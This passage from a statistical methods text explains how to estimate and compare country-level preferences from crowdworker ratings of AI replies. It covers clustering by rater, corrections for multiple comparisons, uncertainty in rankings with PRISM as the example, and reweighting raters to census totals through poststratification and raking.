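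In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis and then added a separate baseline for each rater. Their cleaned version of POPQUORN contained 13,036 ratings from 262 people, about 50 each. The table shows some of the estimated gaps between each group and its reference group, in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

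| Group | Gap without rater baselines | p-value | Gap with rater baselines | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 25 to 29 | −0.30 (0.04) | under 0.001 | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |
| Aged 60 to 64 | 0.20 (0.05) | under 0.001 | 0.19 (0.18) | 0.29 |
| Black or African American | 0.18 (0.04) | under 0.001 | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Non-binary | −0.23 (0.06) | under 0.001 | −0.23 (0.21) | 0.29 |

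The group differences hardly changed, but their standard errors became about three and a half times as large. Fourteen of the 16 differences had been statistically significant at the 5% level, and none still were.

Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so an increase by a factor of about 3.6 implies a design effect of nearly 13. With 50 ratings per person, and ignoring differences between comments, that corresponds to an ICC of about 0.24. For comparing groups of people, the 13,036 ratings gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

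A real difference between the groups is still quite possible under the new results, because the interval for people aged 25 to 29 runs from about 0.6 points below the reference group to almost level with it. The original analysis was wrong about how much evidence there was. Country of residence, like age, is a characteristic of the rater, so an analyst who estimates a country's average from repeated ratings without allowing for differences between raters will make the same mistake. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of offensive or hateful language, none of which included rater baselines.

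They also tested whether patterns would reappear with new raters by randomly splitting the raters in D3CODE, the 21-country dataset, into two halves and fitting the same model to each. Only about 50% of the effects that stood out in one half also stood out in the other. For instance, Egyptian raters' reaction to abusive words differed clearly from that of the American reference group in the first half but not in the second.

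### Four ways to allow for repeated judgements

The easiest remedy is to average each rater's judgements, then apply the t interval to those averages. An analyst with 800 choices from 40 people would calculate 40 personal shares and treat them as 40 scores. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the ICC, because the spread of the personal shares includes both lasting differences between raters and leftover noise. The method also works when one person's judgements are linked in other ways. In PRISM, for example, the pairwise preferences implied by one prompt's scores are far from independent, but they all go into the same rater's average.

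With nine raters, this method works reasonably well if their averages roughly follow a bell curve. It works less well if nearly everyone prefers the same reply, since the interval can then extend past 100% or shrink to zero width. It also weights each rater equally, so it does not suit an analyst who wants every rating to count equally.

Clustered standard errors leave the average over all ratings unchanged and correct its margin of error. For each rater, the analyst adds up the differences between that person's judgements and the country average. The analyst then squares each rater's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of judgements to get the standard error. A rater's differences mostly cancel if their judgements are unrelated, but they accumulate if the rater consistently favours A, which makes the standard error larger.

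The basic version of this method understates uncertainty when raters are few. When every rater makes the same number of judgements, its interval is about 4% narrower than the t interval with 40 raters and 20% narrower with nine. With nine raters, the interval contains the true value about 90% of the time even under favourable conditions. Corrections for small numbers of clusters, such as CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, help, but they still rely on the few raters in the sample to estimate how much raters differ.

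A third approach, the cluster bootstrap, replaces formulas with repeated resampling:

1. Draw n raters at random from the country's n raters, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Keep all the judgements of each rater drawn, and calculate the country figure.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling suits complicated figures that have no convenient formula, such as a ranking of 21 models. It should draw whole raters, because drawing individual judgements treats each one as if it came from a different person and makes the margin too narrow. Drawing raters and then drawing again among each rater's judgements makes the margin too wide, because it counts the noise within raters twice. The job site Indeed compared these schemes in simulations of repeated AI answers to the same inputs. With 200 inputs and five answers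 to each, resampling whole inputs gave 95.2% coverage. Resampling the answers as well gave 98.9%, with intervals about 30% wider.

Two hundred clusters is plenty, but most country samples have fewer. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the bootstrap on much smaller numbers, using AI benchmarks in which many maths problems come from one template, much as many ratings come from one rater. For 100 problems from ten templates, 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time when the calculation ignored templates, and 85% when it resampled whole templates. In a software benchmark whose tasks came from only two code repositories, intervals from resampling repositories contained the true score 53% of the time. Qiu's maths test was harder than resampling ten raters from one country would be, because the ten templates were divided among three difficulty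 levels, but in both cases a handful of clusters gives little information about how much clusters vary.

The fourth option is a mixed model, which estimates the country average and the variation between raters together. Maurer and colleagues used one that gave every rater a baseline. Mixed models handle unequal numbers of judgements well and can include differences between prompts as well as between raters. When the outcome is a choice between two replies, the usual version estimates the preference of a typical rater, and the analyst must convert that estimate to get the country's share.

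With a sample as small as nine raters giving five judgements each, and a true ICC of 0.1, a standard fit will estimate no difference between raters roughly a quarter of the time. The margin of error will then be the same as if all 45 judgements were independent.

A Bayesian mixed model avoids that collapse because it averages over many plausible amounts of variation instead of settling on one. Bowyer and colleagues tested such a model on clustered answers. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of an overall success rate and a degree of variation between clusters, weights each pair by how well it predicts the data, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted success rates. Of the methods they tried, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in small samples. The test favoured the model, however, because the simulated data came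 from the distributions the model assumed. It also used strong clustering, with a median ICC of about 0.6. With nine real raters, the result will depend noticeably on what the analyst assumes about variation between people.

### Borrowing the intraclass correlation

An analyst with nine raters in one country usually has hundreds elsewhere in the dataset, and their ratings can help estimate how much people differ. Qiu tested this idea on the ten-template benchmark, estimating the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 15 other maths questions and using it to widen the ordinary interval. This raised coverage to 93%, compared with 85% for the bootstrap. In the benchmark with two repositories, using an ICC estimated from other AI systems' results raised coverage to 94%.

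The margin of error for one country comes from the Wilson formula, with the effective sample size in place of n. The effective sample size depends on the ICC among raters, which is estimated within each of the other countries and then averaged. Suppose nine raters make 20 choices each and prefer A two-thirds of the time. Treating the 180 choices as independent gives a range of 59% to 73%. An average ICC of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 62 and a range of 54% to 77%. An average ICC of 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 27 and a range of 48% to 81%, which includes an even split.

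The method assumes that people in this country disagree among themselves about as much as people elsewhere do, and nine raters are too few to confirm this. It uses data from other countries only to estimate the amount of disagreement, and calculates the country's average from its own raters. Methods that also use other countries' averages require stronger assumptions.

Qiu's borrowed ICC was unreliable when it came from few questions. When it came from 15 or more, predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation of scores were usually within about 15%. With six questions, they ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. A dataset with 30 countries and 40 raters in each has plenty of people for this purpose.

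### When raters judge the same prompts

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from the choice of people, but a country figure can also be off because of the choice of prompts. If 40 raters all judge the same 20 pairs of replies, a different 20 pairs might have produced a different result, even from the same raters. This matters whenever the figure is meant to describe people's preferences in general, rather than only their preferences on those 20 pairs.

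The earlier model needs one more term, bⱼ, for how much prompt j favours reply A:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

If n raters share T prompts and make N judgements in total, spread evenly, the variance of the country average is

(variance between raters)/n + (variance between prompts)/T + (remaining variance)/N.

Adding raters shrinks the first and third parts but not the second. Suppose a country is evenly split, raters and prompts each account for 10% of the variation in judgements, and 40 raters make 20 judgements each.

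| Prompts used | Margin with 40 raters | Margin with unlimited raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 20 for everyone | 9.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 200, with a random 20 for each rater | 6.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 800, with a different 20 for each rater | 5.9 points | close to 0 |

With only 20 prompts, the margin of error would be nearly seven points even if everyone in the country took part. The last row applies only if the number of prompts grows with the number of raters, as it does in PRISM, where people write their own.

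Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of varied prompts. In Qiu's maths benchmark, the template behind a problem accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in success, so testing ten versions of the same problem added little to testing one. Twenty differently worded questions about abortion would similarly provide little evidence about preferences on other subjects.

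To include both sources of error, the analyst can fit a mixed model with a baseline for each rater and each prompt, or resample raters and prompts together. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied the second approach with DICES, a dataset in which the same 123 raters judged the safety of 350 conversations. They simulated a comparison between an AI model that imitates the raters and a slightly worse version with 30% of its responses randomly altered. In one test, they resampled conversations and then drew raters separately for each conversation, ignoring which ratings came from the same person. In the other, they resampled both conversations and raters, keeping each rater's ratings together.

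Keeping track of which rater gave each rating weakened the evidence. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The difference was larger in a dataset of social media comments where each group of raters had judged a batch of 20. Allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues were comparing models rather than estimating national preferences, and for D3CODE they ran only the analysis that doesn't keep track of raters, but the cause is the same as in POPQUORN.

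Advice about how to spend a rating budget depends on whether ratings of different items are treated as independent. Pandita and Homan (2026) report in *Thesis Proposal* that collecting more ratings per item often improves a comparison of models more than adding items does, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough if each item gets more than ten. The simulations behind these findings assumed independence. When Pandita and colleagues dropped that assumption, the best number of ratings per item in DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one common measure of error.

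All of these corrections require a record of which rater made each judgement, and many public datasets leave this out. With rater identifiers, a team can use a large common pool of prompts and give each person a random selection. Raters in every country then judge the same kind of material, and the figure does not depend on 20 particular prompts.

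## Comparing dozens of countries without being misled by chance

Suppose a dataset reports that 65% of its raters in one country prefer reply A and 40% do in another. Readers will want to know whether the two populations really differ, and if they see 30 such figures, they will look for the highest and lowest. Chance distorts comparisons more than single figures because both figures in a pair contain sampling error. There are also so many pairs among 30 countries that some will differ widely even if preferences are the same in every country.

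### Two countries at a time

Suppose 40 raters in each country choose once between A and B. The variance of the difference between two independent samples is the sum of their variances, so its standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two countries is 11.2 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 22 points, compared with 15.5 for one country alone. Any gap smaller than about 22 points is compatible with no real difference between the countries.

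The number of raters needed in each country depends on the gap the analyst hopes to find:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For true shares of 55% and 45%, n is about 390. A 20-point gap needs about 95 raters per country and a five-point gap about 1,570, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed. With 40 raters per country, the power to detect a 10-point gap is 15%.

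Recruiting 390 raters in each of 30 countries would require 11,700 people. PRISM's whole pool of eligible workers was 389 in New Zealand and 272 in Israel, so some countries could not have supplied enough raters.

Collecting several judgements from each rater reduces the number of raters needed. If each rater makes 20 choices and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, about 57 raters per country are enough to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. If the correlation is 0.3, about 130 are needed. Using the same prompts in both countries also helps, because a prompt that favours A equally in both does not affect the difference. Only prompts that favour A more in one country than in the other still add error.

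Many readers check whether two confidence intervals overlap and, if they do, conclude that there is no evidence of a difference. That test is too strict. If 26 of 40 raters prefer A in one country and 16 of 40 in the other, the Wilson intervals are 50% to 78% and 26% to 55%. They overlap, yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.025. The analyst can build an interval for the gap itself from the Wilson limits. If l₁ is the lower limit for the country with the higher share and u₂ is the upper limit for the other, the lower end of the interval is

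(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²).

The upper end uses the opposite limits and a plus sign. Here the interval runs from 3 to 44 points, which excludes zero.

If two countries' intervals each extend 15.5 points either way, they stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates reaches 31 points, although a gap of 22 is enough for significance. The overlap test is stricter because it doesn't account for how rarely two independent samples are both far off in opposite directions. Requiring separate intervals would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a true 20-point gap from 43% to 16%.

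Another shortcut is to call two countries different when only one of their intervals excludes an even split, which leads to the opposite error. Suppose 27 of 40 raters prefer A in one country and 23 of 40 in another. The gap is 10 points, with a p-value of about 0.36, so the data give almost no reason to think the countries differ. But the first interval, 52% to 80%, lies above an even split and the second, 42% to 71%, does not, so someone using this shortcut would report that only the first country prefers A.

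### Thirty identical countries

Now suppose that exactly half the people in each of 30 countries prefer A, and that 40 raters in each country choose once. There are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of countries. Testing every pair at the 5% level will produce about 22 significant differences on average, all of them false. The count varies a lot between datasets because each country belongs to 29 pairs, so one unusual sample can produce a dozen false findings.

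The highest and lowest countries will typically be about 32 points apart, at roughly 66% and 34%. The gap will exceed 42 points in one dataset out of 20. A report could state that two-thirds of people in one country prefer A and only one-third in another, when the difference comes entirely from which 80 people took part. If each rater made 20 choices, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the typical gap would fall to about 12 points, which is still large enough to be mistaken for a cultural difference.

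Unequal samples make rankings worse, because countries with few raters end up at both the top and the bottom. In an evenly split country, the standard deviation of the estimate is 17 points with nine raters, 8 points with 40 and 3 points with 300. If a ranking includes ten countries with each sample size, all evenly split, the top country will have nine raters about 89% of the time, and so will the bottom country. The countries with 300 raters will be near the middle and look moderate.

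Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, point out that estimates for subgroups are more likely to be large than estimates for the whole sample, because their standard errors are larger. A simple check is to plot each country's estimate against its number of raters. If the estimates vary widely among countries with few raters and converge among countries with many, much of the ranking probably reflects sample size.

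### Why significant gaps are too large

Testing for significance removes many chance differences, but the differences that pass tend to be exaggerated. With 40 raters per country, an observed gap must reach about 22 points to pass. If the true gap is 10 points, the observed gap can pass only when sampling error has more than doubled its size, and sometimes the error also reverses its direction.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a way to calculate the damage. Let D be the true difference and s the standard error of its estimate, and imagine repeating the study many times. The power is

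Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below x. The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the power gives the Type S (sign) error rate, which is the share of significant results that point the wrong way. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference.

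The results for two countries with 40 raters each, one choice per rater and a standard error of 11.2 points are as follows.

| True gap | Chance of significance | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average significant gap | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 5% | 30% | 26 points | 13 times |
| 5 points | 7% | 11% | 27 points | 5.3 times |
| 10 points | 15% | 1.5% | 28 points | 2.8 times |
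| 20 points | 43% | under 0.1% | 30 points | 1.5 times |

The average significant gap is nearly the same in every row. A published gap of 27 points between two samples of 40 is therefore little help in judging whether the true gap is 2 points or 20. With 390 raters per country and a true gap of 10 points, significant results would exaggerate the gap by only about 12% on average.

Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of their menstrual cycles, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had shown that very few voters changed sides during the campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study of that design would have 6% power, 24% of its significant results would have the wrong sign, and its significant results would overstate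 the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

D has to come from outside the study, because the observed gap is the number being checked. It could come from a larger survey on a similar question, or from an estimate of how much countries vary once sampling error is removed. If neither exists, Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of values.

Lakens and colleagues, in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, accept that selecting significant results inflates the estimates, but they prefer other tools to Type S and Type M calculations. One is to test against the smallest difference that matters instead of against zero. If gaps under five points are unimportant, two samples of 40 would need to differ by about 24 points to pass this test. Another is to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant, which here is 22 points. *Type S and M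 errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply from Gelman, who still recommends the calculations to researchers who select results by significance, though he rarely does so himself. The dispute matters little for country tables, because the critical effect size gives readers much the same warning without requiring a guess about the true gap.

### Correcting for many tests

An analyst can begin by testing all the countries together. With n raters in each, one choice per rater and an overall share p̄, the statistic is

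X² = Σ n(p̂ − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where the sum runs over the countries. If 30 countries are identical, X² averages 29 and exceeds 42.6 only 5% of the time. With 40 raters per country, reaching 42.6 requires the country figures to have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, compared with the 7.9 that chance alone produces. The test has 80% power if the true country figures have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points.

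For repeated judgements, the analyst can compare mixed models with and without country. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan and colleagues did this with cultural zones. They fitted a model with baselines for raters and items, added the zones, and used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. It did in six of eight datasets after they corrected for running eight tests.

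A significant overall test shows that some countries differ, but not which ones, and it doesn't prevent false positives when countries are compared in pairs. If one country is truly unusual and the other 29 are identical, the overall test may be significant because of that one country. Testing the 406 pairs among the others at the 5% level will still produce about 20 false positives.

The usual corrections make each test stricter. Suppose an analyst has planned ten comparisons and gets the invented p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Seven are under 0.05.

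| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
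| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value threshold for each test. This keeps the chance of even one false finding among the ten tests to at most 5%. Two of the ten comparisons meet this threshold.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The third p-value passes (0.006 against 0.0063) and the fourth fails, so the analyst reports three differences. Bonferroni's only advantages are that it is easier to explain and turns directly into wider confidence intervals.

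The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are not real. Its limit for the i-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × i/10. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, here the sixth, and reports that difference and all those with smaller p-values. The fourth difference is therefore reported even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own limit of 0.020. On average, up to 5% of findings reported this way will be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related tests, while Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests are related.

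Holm suits a report that will name particular countries, where one false claim could do harm. If a team is searching for differences that it will then check with new raters, Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable.

Corrections for multiple comparisons become very demanding when an analyst compares every pair of countries. With 30 countries there are 435 pairs, so Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.000115, which with 40 raters per country means a gap of about 43 points. Tukey's method, designed for all-pairs comparisons, requires about 42. Making fewer comparisons is often the easiest way to gain power. Comparing each country with the average of all 30 takes only 30 tests, and a country then differs significantly if it is about 24 points from the average. Five pairs chosen in advance would each need a gap of about 29 points.

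### Intervals for ranks

A ranking needs a margin of error too. One method builds it from the corrected pairwise comparisons:

1. Compare the country with each of the others, using a correction that covers all the pairs.
2. Count the countries that are significantly higher. Its best possible rank is one more than that count.
3. Count the countries that are significantly lower. Its worst possible rank is the total number of countries minus that count.

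Suppose the leading country of 30 has a share of 75%, and only two others, at 30% and 32.5%, are more than 42 points below it. Its rank could then be anything from 1 to 28. Printing this range beside "1st" in a table gives readers a much better idea of what 40 raters can establish.

Resampling raters and recalculating the ranks is more common, but it makes rankings look too certain. The observed figures are more spread out than the true values, and resampling treats that extra spread as real. If 30 countries had identical preferences, the one that happened to come first would rank about fourth on average in the resamples, even though it does not truly differ from the others.

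### Does partial pooling make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima object to the usual corrections altogether. The corrections guard against declaring a difference when the true difference is exactly zero, but two countries almost never have exactly the same preferences. The more important mistakes are getting the direction wrong or badly misjudging the size. The corrections also leave each exaggerated estimate unchanged and only widen the interval around it.

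One recommended approach is a multilevel model, which estimates all the countries together and uses partial pooling to draw noisy estimates towards a common value. Pooling shrinks the gaps between countries by a larger proportion than it shrinks their uncertainty, so fewer gaps are significant. If every country's estimate has the same standard error s, and the true country figures have standard deviation τ, pooling multiplies the ratio of each gap to its standard error by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²).

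This correction adapts to the data. With 40 raters per country, s is 7.9 points. If the true figures have a standard deviation of 5 points, a raw gap must reach about 41 points to count as significant. That threshold falls to 28 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and to 24 if it is 20. A Bonferroni correction for all 435 pairs would set the threshold at 43 points in every case.

To test the idea, Gelman and colleagues simulated a study of exam coaching in eight schools, in which the true effects varied little compared with the noise. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and compared the schools in all 28 pairs each time.

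| | True effects vary little: pairs significant | With the correct sign | True effects vary twice as much: pairs significant | With the correct sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate estimates, no correction | 7% | 63% | 12% | 86% |
| Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% | 3% | 96% |

When effects varied little in the simulations, more than a third of the uncorrected "significant" differences had the wrong sign. Separate estimates produced at least one significant pair in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Pooling can also detect more differences than a correction does. For average school mathematics scores in the US states, where the true differences are large relative to the noise, the multilevel model identified more differences with confidence than an analysis that controlled the false discovery rate.

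The simulation favoured the model because the true effects came from the bell curve that the model assumes. In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) dispute the broader claim, arguing that such models are not immune to the problem. They propose an index for checking whether a particular analysis is likely to keep the chance of any false finding below the chosen level. A model's protection depends on how strongly it pools, and a model that overestimates the variation between countries will pool too little.

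Gelman and colleagues acknowledge limits to their approach. Their simplest model treats the groups as exchangeable, which means that nothing known beforehand suggests one should be higher than another. That assumption is doubtful when the countries include several close neighbours, and the model then needs to include what is known about them. Studies with many outcomes and overlapping subgroups are even harder to model. Gelman and colleagues also accept that classical corrections may be reasonable when the true differences are very close to zero.

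For a table of 30 countries on one question, the multilevel model is the better choice because it improves the estimates as well as the tests. It does not correct for comparisons the analyst made but left out of the model.

### Comparisons that readers never see

A correction works only if the analyst counts all the tests, including those that produced nothing interesting. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study which reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey had three waves and rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, which the researcher could have divided in several ways, so they count 20 plausible comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025, so the finding would not be significant after correction.

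Analysts have even more choices in country studies. They can define countries by birth or residence, use all conversations or any of PRISM's three types, and measure preference by average score, win rate or share of first places. Those options give 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 analyses of the same two countries. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 71%. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Even an analyst who runs a single test faces this problem if they picked the test after noticing a pattern in the data, because they have already chosen among many possible comparisons.

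Choosing striking items has a similar effect. Suppose raters in two identical countries, 40 in each, judge the same 200 pairs of replies. The two groups will typically differ by more than 30 points on the pair that divides them most. The most divisive examples in a paper can therefore seem to illustrate cultural difference whether or not there is any.

Analysts have the most freedom in how they group countries, because the same 30 countries can be grouped by region, language, income or culture. An analyst who sees that several high-scoring countries are Catholic, or coastal, can develop a theory to explain a pattern that arose by chance in sampling.

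The best protection is to write down the main comparison, the definition of a country and the outcome before looking at the results. If the data are already public, a team can explore the data from half of the raters and test its findings on the other half. It can also report the result under every reasonable set of choices, which is called multiverse analysis. In the reply that Lakens published, Gelman says he finds this useful for understanding other people's research but would rather fit one multilevel model that includes the alternatives.

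### How much of PRISM's regional variation could be chance

In PRISM's analysis of conversation topics, Kirk and colleagues used regressions to test 638 links between a topic and a rater's background, not counting the effects of conversation type. The standard errors allowed for several conversations from the same person. Seventy-three of the links were significant at the 1% level.

If none of the links were real, about six would have passed rather than 73, so raters' backgrounds do have some connection with what they ask about. Dividing the expected 6.4 by 73 gives a false discovery rate of roughly 9%, but doesn't identify which findings are false. All 73 would also pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% rate, because its limit at position 73 is 0.10 × 73/638 = 0.011, slightly above the threshold they have already met. The true number of false findings may be somewhat higher, because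 clustered standard errors tend to be too small for groups with few members, such as PRISM's 21 non-binary raters.

The regressions compare every region with the United States, so a single American habit can produce several significant results, and the 73 links are not 73 separate discoveries. For example, the gap between Americans and other raters on questions about abortion is perhaps better read as one finding about Americans. *Bayesian estimation in multiple comparisons* notes that this common design also requires an extra step to compare other pairs, such as Africa and Asia.

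Regional labels can also hide the cause of a difference. Raters from the "Middle East" were significantly more likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them were from Israel and 57% identified as Jewish. Kirk and colleagues note that nationality, religion or ethnicity could explain the link. The effects are also small, since the regressions explain 3% of the variation in topic choice on average.

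PRISM's regional rankings of models provide weaker evidence. In the most striking shifts, mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa and llama-7b fell seven places in Asia. PRISM has 118 raters born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa, and 60 born in Asia. The rankings used a balanced subset containing 83% of all raters, so they probably included fewer raters from these regions.

Kirk and colleagues tested how stable rankings are at such sizes by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same balanced subset of 1,246 people. Samples of 100 people were so noisy that collective preference was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models. In very small samples, almost any model could rank highly, because the available comparisons are divided among the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models.

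| People sampled | Comparisons between models | Comparisons per pair of models | People who rated each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,246 | 35,320 | 168 | 791 |
| 500 | 14,167 | 67 | 317 |
| 100 | 2,835 | 14 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,417 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 283 | 1 | 6 |

By a rough calculation, a model could easily move three places or more in the ranking by chance in a sample of 100 people. Each model takes part in about 270 comparisons in such a sample. If these were all independent, the margin of error on its win rate would be six points either way, but they come from only 63 people, so the real margin is wider. In the full data, the top model won 71% of its comparisons on average. If the middle model won about half, neighbouring models in the upper part of the ranking were only about two points apart.

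Seven places is a larger move than that, but it is also one of the largest that Kirk and colleagues found. Nine regions in PRISM have at least 50 raters, and each region ranks 21 models, so there are 189 shifts to search through. The largest of 189 noisy estimates usually exaggerates the true shift. Models in the middle of the ranking also move for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues found that these models changed places when scores were combined differently or the tie threshold changed, while the top and bottom models stayed in place.

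Because PRISM includes rater identifiers, anyone can test the regional shifts properly:

1. Shuffle the region labels among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together.
2. Recalculate every region's ranking and record the largest shift for any model in any region.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and find the size that the largest shift exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles.

A seven-place shift larger than that limit would be unlikely to come from sampling error, even after allowing for the search through 189 shifts. It could still come from differences in what people asked about, since raters in each region chose their own topics. Shuffling the labels only among people who raised the same topic would control for this, but with 118 raters and 22 topics, each topic has only about five raters on average.

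## Reweighting a country's raters to match its census

Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than other people in their country, which can bias a country's estimate in ways that confidence intervals and significance tests do not reflect. Survey researchers correct part of this error by giving extra weight to the kinds of people their sample has too few of. The correction requires reliable population totals and usually makes the estimate less precise, which matters a great deal with only a few dozen raters.

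### Poststratification

Poststratification means estimating the preference in each group separately and then averaging the groups in proportion to their shares of the population:

1. Choose characteristics that probably affect the preference and that the census also records, such as age and gender.
2. Sort the raters into cells, which are groups defined by crossing those characteristics, such as women under 40.
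3. Calculate the share who prefer reply A in each cell.
4. Multiply each result by the cell's share of the population, and add them up.

Suppose half of a country's adults are under 40, but 48 of its 60 raters are. In the population, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer A, so the true figure is 50%. The raters' simple average tends towards 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, because it gives younger people too much weight. Poststratification gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

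The analyst can get the same answer by weighting each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each younger rater and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each older one, so an older rater counts four times as much. If each rater made several choices, the analyst applies the weight to that rater's average.

### What weighting costs

The weighted figure depends heavily on 12 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the resulting loss of precision:

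effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 60 and their squares to 48 × 0.625² + 12 × 2.5² = 93.75, so the effective sample size is 3,600/93.75 = 38.4. The standard error rises from 6.3 to 7.9 points, about what 40 well-balanced raters would give. Kish's formula is exact here because opinion is as divided in one age group as in the other, but it is an approximation in most real samples.

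Whether reweighting is worthwhile depends on how much the two age groups differ. The simple average is biased by 0.3 times that difference, because younger people make up 80% of the sample but only 50% of the population. The total error is √(bias² + standard error²). The table shows the total error for a country that is evenly split overall.

| Age gap in preference | Total error, unweighted | Total error, weighted |
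| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 points | 7.1 points | 8.0 points |
| 16 points | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 20 points | 8.7 points | 7.9 points |
| 30 points | 10.9 points | 7.7 points |

Weighting lowers the total error only if the age gap is larger than about 16 points. The break-even gap is about 19 points with 40 raters and the same imbalance, and about five points with 600 raters. National pollsters therefore weight almost automatically, while an analyst with a few dozen raters has reason to hesitate.

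The age gap estimated from the 60 raters has a margin of error of about 31 points, which is too wide to show which side of the line the country is on. The analyst needs outside evidence, such as the age gap among all the raters in the dataset. Multilevel models can combine that evidence with the census shares.

Weighting on a characteristic unrelated to the preference adds noise without removing bias. With small samples, weighting on one or two characteristics related to the preference is better than weighting on everything the census records.

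### Raking

Poststratification on age and gender together requires the population of every age-gender combination. Many statistical offices publish only separate totals for each characteristic, which are enough for raking. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all of them.

Suppose the same 60 raters include 39 men and 21 women, in a population that is half male. Matching age first leaves men with 41.25 of the 60 units of weight. The analyst then multiplies every man's weight by 30/41.25 and every woman's by 30/18.75. This corrects the gender balance but gives the younger group slightly too much weight, at 31.6 units, so the analyst adjusts for age again. After a few rounds the changes are negligible.

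| Group | Raters | Total weight after matching age | After matching gender | Final total weight | Final weight per rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men under 40 | 30 | 18.75 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 0.43 |
| Women under 40 | 18 | 11.25 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 0.95 |
| Men 40 and over | 9 | 22.5 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 1.91 |
| Women 40 and over | 3 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 4.27 |

Each older woman now counts ten times as much as each younger man, and the effective sample size has dropped to 33.

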